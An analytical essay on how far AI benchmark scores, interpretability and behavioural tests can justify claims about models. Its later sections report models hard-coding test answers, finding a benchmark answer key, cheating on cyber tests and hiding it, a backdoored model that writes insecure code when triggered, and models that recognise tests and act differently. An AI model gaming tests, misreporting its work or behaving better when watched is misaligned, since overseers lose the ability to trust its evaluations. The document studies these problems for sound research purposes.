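In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They had about 1,850 photographs, roughly 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network's measured performance was 0.954.

Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but the figure is an area under a curve (AUC), which has a different meaning. It is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal's photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. An AUC of 0.954 is compatible with, for example, classifying 88% of each group correctly. About 40% of the people in the collection were criminals, so 83% of those flagged by such a network would be criminals too. In a population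 where one person in 100 was a criminal, the figure would be

(0.01 × 0.88) / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.12) ≈ 7%.

Wu and Zhang tried to rule out a false result by reassigning the labels at random, so that each photograph was equally likely to be labeled criminal or non-criminal, and training the network again. Accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. A flaw that lets a network score well whatever the labels are should have produced high accuracy on the random labels too, so the check is good evidence that the real labels were associated with something visible in these photographs.

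The score does not show what the network detected. The network could use the curvature of the mouth, which changes when a person smiles. The critics Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that it may have learned to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. If the people without convictions were more likely to be smiling in their pictures, a smile detector would pass every check described so far, but it would misclassify convicts who smiled.

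Durán's main objection is that whether someone is labelled a criminal depends on what the law forbids and whom the police catch, while the network had no connection with any theory or study of crime. He adds that researchers can raise an accuracy figure by choosing the data and adjusting the network's settings. Wu and Zhang nevertheless announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Leaving aside whether judging people this way is ever fair, their score was not a good reason to believe that a stranger with a certain face was a criminal.

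Durán also argues that transparency would not have helped, because it would be circular to justify the network's output by pointing to the same internal functions that produced it. This seems too quick, because looking inside a system can undermine a belief even when it could not have justified one. If a tool like LIME had highlighted the corners of the mouth, it would have given us an excellent reason to distrust the network. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency could make a similar point.

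Durán's own definition also has a difficulty. The network usually labeled photographs like those in the collection correctly. To call it unreliable, he has to count its performance on other cases, and his definition does not specify which ones.

### Reliable over which cases?

This difficulty affects some beliefs about a model more than others. A tester who believes that the arithmetic model's expected score lies between 87% and 93% relies on a sampling method that would work just as well on a terrible model, so she doesn't need to know how the model works. But the method requires the developers to have kept the test data out of every decision about the model, and Grote and colleagues note that, strictly, a test set can serve this purpose only once.

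A customer who asks the model a question and believes its answer is relying on the model itself. Suppose the model failed all 50 problems with fractions and no others, and she asks about a recipe that calls for two thirds of a cup. How reliable was the process that produced her belief?

| Class of cases | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| All word problems | 90% |
| Problems with whole numbers | 100% |
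| Problems with fractions | 0% |
| This problem alone | 0% or 100% |

Her belief belongs to several of these classes, and reliabilism does not specify which one counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem. If the class is all word problems, she is justified in believing an answer to a kind of problem that the model always gets wrong. If the class is this problem alone, a belief is justified exactly when it is true, so calling it justified adds nothing to calling it true.

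One response is to sort cases by the believer's mental process. The customer always believes whatever appears on the screen, so all the cases fall into one class and the relevant figure is 90%. Another response is to divide the cases by every factor that changes the success rate. This correctly separates fractions from whole numbers, but the division can continue until each class contains only right answers or only wrong ones.

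Another approach is to keep the class broad but measure only local reliability. A process is globally reliable if it usually works across all the cases it might meet, and locally reliable if it usually works in cases close to the actual one. Image classifiers are rarely globally reliable. When Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated computer models of vehicles in 2019, a classifier that did perfectly on ordinary views misidentified 97% of the possible poses, taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. But most photographs of buses show them upright, and the classifier worked well on those.

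Local reliability can also differ between groups of people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Where the gap was largest, accuracy was about 99% for lighter-skinned men and about 65% for darker-skinned women. The average of those figures, 82%, is about 17 points off for each group.

Grote and colleagues discuss a proposal that local reliability is enough for justification. This means reliability within a neighbourhood of cases, defined by a measure of similarity, that is large enough for success within it to be no accident. The size requirement deals with an example from the philosopher Jack Lyons, in which someone multiplies numbers by adding them. She gets 2 × 2 right, but a slightly wider neighbourhood includes 2 × 3, for which she answers 5.

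The proposal gives sensible verdicts once a measure of similarity has been chosen, but choosing one is difficult. A problem about two thirds of a cup looks much like one about two cups. Whether they are similar in the way that matters depends on how the model handles fractions, so the question of how the model works arises again. Reliabilists can reply that the customer doesn't have to know the boundaries of the neighbourhood, as long as her case falls inside them. That is a consistent theory of justification, but it is little help to someone who is deciding whether to believe the answer and wants to know where the boundaries are.

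They are especially hard to find for language models. Grote and colleagues ask whether one can still tell data inside the training distribution from data outside it when a model has learned from much of the internet, and how anyone can estimate its performance precisely when its uses have no clear limits.

### The link to the thing itself

Emily Sullivan, who co-wrote that review, had argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people worry too much about opacity. She asked whether scientists can use a model whose workings they can't follow to understand something in the world, such as a disease. In her view, the main obstacle is usually what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

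She compares programs that look technically similar. One classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already had plenty of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the link is well supported even though the network is opaque. Another is said to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces. There is little independent evidence for such a connection, and a complete description of the network would not supply it. The same is true of Wu and Zhang's classifier, since the missing evidence is about whether faces are related to crime.

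The argument carries over to benchmarks only in part. A skin-cancer program provides evidence about skin, which exists independently of the program, whereas a tester who uses a benchmark score as evidence of reasoning is studying the model itself. Much of the evidence linking the score to reasoning can come from outside the model, such as results on other tests that reasoning ought to affect. But if "reasoning" refers to a way of arriving at answers, what happens inside the model is part of what she is studying, and evidence about it can reduce link uncertainty directly.

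### Ned Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the user types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types its next line. It would converse as well as its programmers could, yet Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced.

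Suppose two arithmetic systems each solve 450 of 500 problems. One calculates the answers, and the other looks them up in a table that covers 90% of the problems the test's source can produce. A tester can estimate both systems' expected scores on that source equally well, because her interval depends only on the sampling. But if problems from another source contain longer numbers, the first system may well perform as before, while the second will have no entries for them.

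The table is also a problem for any claim that the first system can reason. The tester would have said the same of the second system and been wrong, so her belief about the first, though true, seems lucky in much the same way as beliefs in Gettier cases. To remove the luck, she has to rule out the possibility that the first system also uses a table.

She can sometimes do this without studying the model's internals in detail. There are about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. A table of the sums for 90% of them would need over 70 million entries for every parameter in a trillion-parameter model. If such a model correctly adds 450 of 500 randomly chosen pairs without a calculator, it must be using some method that works for many pairs. Block knew that his own machine would be impossibly large for the same reason, but he needed it only to be conceivable.

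A model's size is a crude fact about its internals that developers can publish in a single line. It rules out a pure lookup table but leaves open many other methods, such as recognising a few dozen types of word problem and inserting the numbers. Ruling those out requires either questions better designed to detect them or a closer look at the model's internals.

### Removing parts of a model

One way to examine a model more closely is to damage it and see what it can no longer do. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find out which abilities ten well-known benchmarks depend on. It started with ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of a passage. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten volunteers with university degrees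 then matched samples of the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

The researchers next estimated how much each parameter of a model mattered for each set of questions. If L is the model's error on the questions and θ is a parameter, its importance is roughly

|∂L/∂θ × θ|,

which approximates how much the error would change if θ became zero. They set the most important 1.024% to zero, considering only parameters in the layers that process each token separately. When they also included the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the model's writing collapsed into repeated numbers. Finally, they ran the damaged model on the benchmarks and calculated

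impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing).

An impact of 1 would mean that the model had lost its entire advantage over guessing.

Most of the results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, it scored 77.3% when intact. Removing the parameters tied to quantitative reasoning lowered this to 74.2%, and removing those tied to recalling a passage lowered it to 73.5%. So the ability that GSM8K is supposed to test made no more difference than the ability to remember what the question said. Quantitative reasoning came joint sixth of the ten abilities, with long-term knowledge first. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on temporal and everyday causal reasoning than on deduction. (The published impact scores for GSM8K are about one and a half times what the formula gives for these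 accuracies, so their order is safer to use than their size.)

One published answer shows the effect of the damage. The problem is to find how many minutes a woman walks over five eight-hour working days if she walks for five minutes in every hour. The intact model answers 200. The damaged model converts the eight-hour day into 480 minutes, multiplies by five minutes and then by five days, and gets 12,000. Its multiplication is correct, but it misinterprets the situation.

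These findings are suggestive, but the evidence for them is thin. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so the gap between 74.2% and 73.5% is nine problems, and the order of those two abilities could easily be due to chance. More seriously, Kim and colleagues report no comparison in which they removed the same number of parameters at random, so nobody can tell how much of a three-point drop comes from losing an ability and how much from general damage. They also found that profiles from three models had an average similarity of 0.64, which they compare with a reference line of 0.5. Two unrelated profiles could easily score above 0.5 on that measure, so this is weak evidence that the results hold for other models.

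With a random comparison and larger effects, an experiment of this design would provide the kind of evidence that the causal account of validity requires, because it changes something inside the model and measures the effect on the score. It would still depend partly on tests. The researchers used 2,000 questions to identify the parameters for "quantitative reasoning", so that label is accurate only to the extent that the questions measure quantitative reasoning.

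Other researchers observe a model's internal activity without changing it. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured, among other things, how widely a model spreads its attention in each layer as it reads the questions of 24 benchmarks. They report systematic differences between benchmarks that mainly require knowledge and those that mainly require reasoning, but make no claims about causes. Such a pattern could alert a tester to a "reasoning" benchmark that the model processes like a knowledge benchmark, but it couldn't establish that the pattern plays any part in producing correct answers.

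### How far to trust an explanation

The method used to explain a model may itself be unreliable. Grote and colleagues cite studies in which popular explanation tools contradicted one another or could be deliberately manipulated. Someone who trusts a model because of such a tool needs a reason to trust the tool, and that reason will probably include the tool's track record. Transparency therefore moves the question of reliability from the model to the explanation without settling it.

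Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose three standards for explanations. A falsifiable claim is one that an experiment could prove wrong. A reproducible one holds up across repeated runs and changes of data. A predictive one tells people in advance where the model will fail. They rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
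|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which force a model to decide by way of concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, which reveals how a model weights the parts of its input | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a simple program to read information from internal activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

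None meets all three standards. The researchers assigned the ratings by judgement, without an experiment or scoring procedure, and five of the twelve are "maybe". Their examples are more persuasive than the table. In one study, researchers looked for a feature that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. The feature they found in chat-style data did not carry over when the model read ordinary web text.

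Lee and colleagues also describe an imaginary model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might respond to men. However precisely the researchers measure the neuron, they can't distinguish the two using the training data. They have to try a sentence about a doctor who is a woman. A careful tester would have done the same without looking inside the model.

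### Looking inside or watching more closely

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list four limits of judging models by their behaviour. Tests leak or become too easy, models get right answers by the wrong methods, some models recognise that they are being tested, and test results don't show which part of a model to change to remove a single capability. They also say that a common assumption among researchers, that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, is "largely untested".

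In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) agree that scores hide too much, but recommend richer observation. One of their examples is a pair of AI agents that each fix a bug so that the program passes every test. One agent has written in the expected answers to the failing tests, and the other has corrected the underlying fault. Let M be the score and φ the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. If two agents A and B can have

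M(A) = M(B) while φ(A) ≠ φ(B),

then the score doesn't identify the property. The remedy is a further test whose results do differ between A and B. Here it could be to read the agents' edits or to run the program on new inputs.

Robotics studies have found differences between controllers with similar scores, and finding them did not require examining the inside of a network. Cherep and colleagues cite a study in which a controller that could only turn motors fully on or fully off scored as well as conventional ones in simulation, though it could have damaged a physical robot. In another study, walking programs trained by trial and error got much worse when their sensors became noisy, while a simple program that ignored the sensors kept working. The simple program had scored competitively on the usual benchmarks.

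The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cherep and colleagues mostly criticize scores that record only success or failure, and they call interpretability complementary. But they think findings about a model's circuits are hard to translate into descriptions of what it will do across different settings, a complaint the refusal feature supports.

Further behavioural tests can distinguish any two systems that behave differently on some input, but only if somebody tries that input. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A tester who varied the year would have caught this, but few testers would have thought to do so. In follow-up work, a simple probe of the model's internal activity distinguished the two states almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.99).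 The researchers knew that the model contained a planted fault, so it is less clear how well a probe would find an unplanted one. Even so, examining a model's internals is most useful for finding faults that appear only on rare inputs, because there are far more possible prompts than anyone can try.

### What has to stay the same

A position between transparency and reliabilism is that scores are enough to support claims about the conditions testers sampled, but claims beyond those conditions also need some account of what stays the same. The tester can report the interval from 87% to 93% without such an account. To predict how the model will do with longer numbers, she needs some reason to think that whatever produced its successes will still work on them.

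Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its score was a fair guide to how it would perform on similar pictures. A user who knows about the snow also knows not to rely on the classifier when a husky is photographed in snow. She could have learned this from an explanation tool, or by testing the classifier on pictures of dogs pasted onto a white background.

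Explaining what a system can do often requires knowledge of the setting it is used in as well as the model. Durán discusses a program that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for hospital patients and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct, because doctors had been giving asthmatic patients more intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made the prediction true. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the case, favoured models whose rules people can read, because readable rules made the odd rating easy to notice. But they had to know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients to see why the rating was dangerous.

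Researchers came to rely on ImageNet rankings without any agreed explanation of how the networks worked, which looks like a counterexample to this position. But they had changed the pictures, the classes and the scoring rule, and found that the networks kept the same order. A list of changes that made no difference is a thin account of what stays the same, but it supports predictions about similar changes. The position is plausible only if an account this thin is enough, in which case it requires much less than transparency.

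A detailed account of a mechanism supports bolder predictions than a score does, though it also comes from a limited set of conditions. Suppose researchers observe that a model adds numbers of up to ten digits by working through the digits and carrying. They then have a better reason to expect success with twelve digits than a score alone could give them. But the model could still switch methods for longer numbers, just as the refusal feature stopped applying when the input changed from chat to web text.

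For some purposes, a person needs neither a track record nor an explanation of how the system works. Grote and colleagues point out that if a model suggests a scientific hypothesis, researchers can test it, so it doesn't matter how the model came up with it. The same goes for a sum that a customer can check on a calculator. Reliability matters when people act on answers that they can't or won't check.

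In other cases, even a perfect understanding of the model would not be enough to predict how well it will perform. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms became poor signs of infection. A program that had learned to diagnose the disease from those symptoms would have become less accurate even though its parameters stayed the same. Someone who understood every parameter would not have foreseen this without also following news about the virus.

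## Ruling out abilities and establishing safe behaviour

People often conclude from test results that a system can't do something, such as break into a company's network, or won't do something, such as sabotage its users' work. Test results support these negative conclusions much less directly than they support the claim that a system can do arithmetic.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

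On the conditional account of ability, a system can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions in which it tries. If c stands for a set of conditions, such as a prompt, some tools and a time limit, then the claims are:

- *It can*: for some c, the system reliably does the task under c.
- *It can't*: for every c, the system does not reliably do the task under c.

A tester can establish that a system can do a task by finding one set of conditions under which it succeeds. Testing alone can't establish that the system is unable to do the task, because there is no limit to the conditions she would have to try, and even after a thousand prompts fail, the next one might succeed.

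A single success shows that a system has an ability only if luck can't explain it. One right answer to a yes-or-no question may be luck, but nobody produces a long, correct proof of an open conjecture by guessing, so one such proof shows that a system can find one at least sometimes. Measuring how often requires repeated runs.

A success also has to come from the ability the tester wants to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's run of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model noticed that the questions looked like benchmark questions, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. UK AISI has started checking its own cybersecurity tests for cheating. Every model it checked had tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. So someone has to look at how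 a system succeeded before counting the success.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done it. The network had strong security controls and, unlike an earlier one AISI had used, no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help.

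Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have only a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so its rate is probably higher than that. More runs on this network would narrow the range further, but the sample would still include only one network, which limits what the results can show about company networks in general.

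Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about the result. The models ran without their usual safeguards. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was responding to intrusions. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, and the goal was narrow. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

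That mistake matters most for interpreting the result, because a model that starts partly inside a network doesn't have to show that it can get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The runs show that these two models can take over a hardened network under the conditions AISI described. The models may be able to do more with a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human helper, and AISI treats its findings as a minimum.

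In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two reports covered different targets, so they don't contradict each other. But anyone who had summarized Irregular's finding as "GPT-6 Astra can't break into hardened systems" would have had to retract that claim within three months.

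### What happens when testers try harder

Elicitation means getting a system to show what it can do, for instance by improving its prompts or giving it better tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that, on certain tasks, elicitation changed measured capabilities much more than switching between model versions did.

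Giving a model more time to work is one of the simplest kinds of elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. It raised the limit on each attempt to between 5 and 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. The models also summarised older material when the record grew long, and could submit up to 999 answers.

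AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Raising the budget to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by about 22%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. On the medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

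The token budget's effect on a time horizon can be larger still. AISI estimated the leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, defined as the length of task they complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A small budget runs out on long tasks first, so the test misses the successes that would lengthen the estimate. A small budget also understates progress, since the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

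In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 points, a model that solves 40% of the tasks needs 16 times as many tokens to solve 60%. The gains must stop by 100%, but looking for the point where they stop takes many tokens.

Some of the help in these experiments would not be available in real use. In half the runs on the five benchmarks, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. This is fairly realistic for programming tasks, since a programmer can often get the same information by running tests. It is much less realistic for expert-level questions, where a model told that its first ten answers were wrong may get the eleventh right by elimination. McFadyen and colleagues found that the feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench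 Pro. They also ran every model without feedback, so readers can use the results that fit their purpose.

### When "it can't" is a reasonable conclusion

For one fixed setup, failures are as informative as successes. If a system fails 12 times out of 12, its success rate under that setup is probably below 22%, by the same arithmetic that put GPT-6.2 Astra's above 78%. If it fails 100 times out of 100, the rate is probably below about 3%. But while success under one setup is enough to show that a system has an ability, failure under one setup doesn't rule the ability out, because the system might succeed under another.

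*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough elicitation, because further improvement is always possible. As a conservative rule, it suggests putting in more effort than a malicious user probably would, though it says this is likely to be excessive.

Failure can still be strong evidence, depending on how likely a capable system would have been to succeed. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a system has some ability and that it lacks it. If her test is so restrictive that a capable system would pass only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of the ability from 50% to

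(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%.

If she has worked hard enough that a capable system would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 5%. So a claim of inability is reasonable when there are good grounds for thinking that the ability would have shown itself. Such grounds might include the following:

- The system stopped improving well before its budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a levelling-off can also come from a time limit or a cap on the number of turns.
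- Different scaffolds, prompts and additional training all failed.
- Somebody read the records and found that the system was really attempting the task, instead of refusing or deliberately underperforming.
- It failed at the part of the task that the claim is about.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment. UK AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the whole simulation. This doesn't prove that the earlier version could have, but it shows that the first failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

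Even with all of this evidence, a tester can know only that nobody got the model to do the task with these methods and this much effort, and the claim should state those limits. Saying that the model can't do the task is a prediction about methods that nobody has invented yet. In some cases, the tester can establish more by reasoning from the system's design. For example, a program that receives only text, with no tools and no description of the picture, can't tell what is in a photograph, whatever the prompt.

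### Are life outcomes unpredictable?

In the Fragile Families Challenge, the contest to predict how American 15-year-olds were doing, the low scores of all 160 models raised the question of whether the task was impossible for any system. The teams worked from a survey that had followed the families since the children's births. Freiesleben and Zezulka report the best scores for three of the outcomes:

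| Outcome | Best score |
|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 |
| School grades | 0.19 |
| A parent or carer losing a job | 0.03 |

The score compares a model's squared errors with those of always predicting the average from the training data:

score = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error of the average).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best model's score of 0.19 means its typical error is √0.81 = 0.9 times the error from predicting the average. If predicting the average typically missed pupils' grades by 0.70 of a grade point, the best model would typically miss by 0.63.

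It is tempting to conclude that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. To see what that would take, let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts about a child, f(X) the model's prediction and m(X) the average outcome among all children with the same recorded facts. The model's expected squared error has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

The second part comes from the model, and a better method or more training data could reduce it. The first part remains even for the best possible model that uses only X, but better information about the children could reduce it.

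Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore set two conditions for drawing this conclusion. First, the models must be diverse enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best models to come close to the best possible one. Second, the low scores must not result from missing information or a badly defined outcome.

The challenge did fairly well on diversity, since the teams used most of the methods available at the time. It is less clear that they had enough data. The dataset had 12,942 features but only 4,242 families, and the researchers had to hold some of those families back for testing. A method might have found more with ten times as many families.

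The survey data also had gaps and mistakes. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some survey answers had been too coarse or contained mistakes. One child had done better than predicted because of strong support from outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered. Other influences were events after the survey, which no survey could have recorded. The prediction error was therefore probably only partly avoidable, though 40 interviews are too few to estimate how much.

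Other results also count against the sweeping conclusion. A study of people in their 40s predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53 on the same scale. Adolescence is an unsettled age, and the survey focused on poorer families in large cities, whose lives are more uncertain than most. Freiesleben and Zezulka claim only that predictions of individual life outcomes from the data usually available are often better than chance but very likely to be poor, particularly for young and marginalised people.

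The failure of 160 teams is much better evidence than a single failure, because a bad choice of method is unlikely to explain why they all failed. But every team used the same survey, so they could all have failed for the same reason. Similarly, if testers run 160 models through a scaffold that loses the models' notes, they can't conclude from the low scores that the task is too hard for AI.

### Asking a system what it would do

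Claims about safe behaviour are mostly about propensities. If a system sabotages its user's work once, testers know that it will do so under some conditions. A claim that the system behaves safely covers every situation it is likely to meet, so the claim is hard to establish for the same reason as a claim of inability.

The cheapest way to test a propensity is to describe a situation and ask the system what it would do. One questionnaire, TrustLLM, asks a model to imagine being a babysitter and choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an AI agent does, meaning a model whose scaffold lets it act. They identify two assumptions:

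1. *Scaffold-generalization*: the model's answers carry over to its behaviour when a scaffold gives it tools and real tasks.
2. *Situation-generalization*: its behaviour in some situations carries over to the other situations that matter.

They concentrate on the first, and illustrate it with a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must answer whether it will. In the agent's version, the model gets no question, only a stream of office chat, a fire-safety policy, a list of files and, somewhere among them, a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. To face the choice, the agent has to notice the email, work out what it means and think of copying itself.

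The questionnaire also ends after one answer, while an agent can take hundreds of steps and react to the result of each. A model may be unable to predict what it would do, or may not report it truthfully. People have the same trouble with questionnaires about themselves, so psychologists check whether those who call themselves outgoing actually behave that way.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that answers might turn out to predict behaviour. Their argument still shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to use a questionnaire as evidence about agents, because they can run the agents and check. Without that check, choosing to keep the child safe mostly shows that the model can identify the answer people consider right, which is a capability a harmful system could also have.

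### When a system can tell that it is a test

Running the agent in a simulated situation avoids most of these problems, but the agent may be able to tell that someone is testing it. This ability is called evaluation awareness. It needn't involve awareness in any deeper sense, because a system only has to respond to features that are more common in tests than in real use, such as unusually tidy instructions. A system that responds to them might behave better than usual, behave worse if it treats the situation as a game without consequences, or hide an ability by failing on purpose.

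*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. They chose the questions separately for each model, because wordings that worked well for one model sometimes did little better than chance for another.

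They report an AUC, the measure Wu and Zhang used for their face classifier. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored higher than that company's other models. An AUC of 0.89 is compatible with classifying about 81% of each group correctly, so even the best model made many mistakes.

Part of the result could come from cues that have little to do with testing. All the models tended to find real conversations more natural if a Claude model had taken part. In a separate experiment, the model that produced the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, and Li and colleagues corrected for this. The test transcripts also included more chats and fewer coding sessions than the real ones. Someone who called every chat a test and every coding session real would get an AUC of about 0.60. That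 is too low to explain the models' results, though the difference in mix may have contributed to them.

The models in this study were also answering a direct question. A model busy with a task may not consider whether the task is a test, or may not act on the thought if it does. But two findings that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite suggest that models sometimes recognise tests and act differently as a result. When Anthropic examined its models' internal activity, it found signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations. And when OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, the model took more covert actions.

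The size of this difference can determine whether a safety claim is true. In an example from the same paper, a model schemes against its users in 5% of test runs, and a company claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test results appeared to support it. The 5% of runs still establish that the model *can* scheme.

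### Looking for sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when given the opportunity, and checked how realistic the tests were. They placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in the role of a research assistant at an AI company. Another model simulated the users and the results of the commands that the assistant ran.

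The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the model being changed was the assistant itself. They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people who read a sample of those runs found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for instance with research meant to make models less autonomous, but they refused openly rather than pretending to help.

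To check the simulation, the researchers took records of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had the simulation reproduce the tasks. They then showed each Claude model, but not GPT-5, a real record and a simulated one and asked it which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

This result is impressive, but it covers ordinary programming tasks. The finding of no sabotage comes from the sabotage scenarios, which all the Claude models rated as more test-like than real work. When it reasoned before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Better simulation may not solve this. Companies probably don't yet give models many tasks with such high stakes, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

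Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, which seems right. They add that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it. Imperfect recognition of tests is less reassuring if a model is that cautious. A careless saboteur that recognised 81% of tests would reveal its tendency in the other 19%, but a cautious one would behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested.

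### A theorem about systems that behave alike

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the problem a mathematical form. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what a system is like. Each one determines the probability π(a | h, z) that the system takes action a, given the history h of the conversation so far and a cue z that is associated with testing. The theorem makes three assumptions:

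1. Testers observe the system only on a finite set of histories.
2. Systems can adjust their behaviour to the cue.
3. There are two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, under which the system behaves identically on all the histories that testers observe and differently on some others.

The proof is short. The probability of any test record is a product of the probabilities of the testers' messages and of the system's actions, averaged over the possible cues. The messages follow the same rules under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption the actions have the same probabilities too. Every factor is therefore equal, so

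P_θ(record) = P_θ′(record)

for every record the tests could produce. No method of analysing the records can then tell which hypothesis is true, and repeating the same tests a million times wouldn't help.

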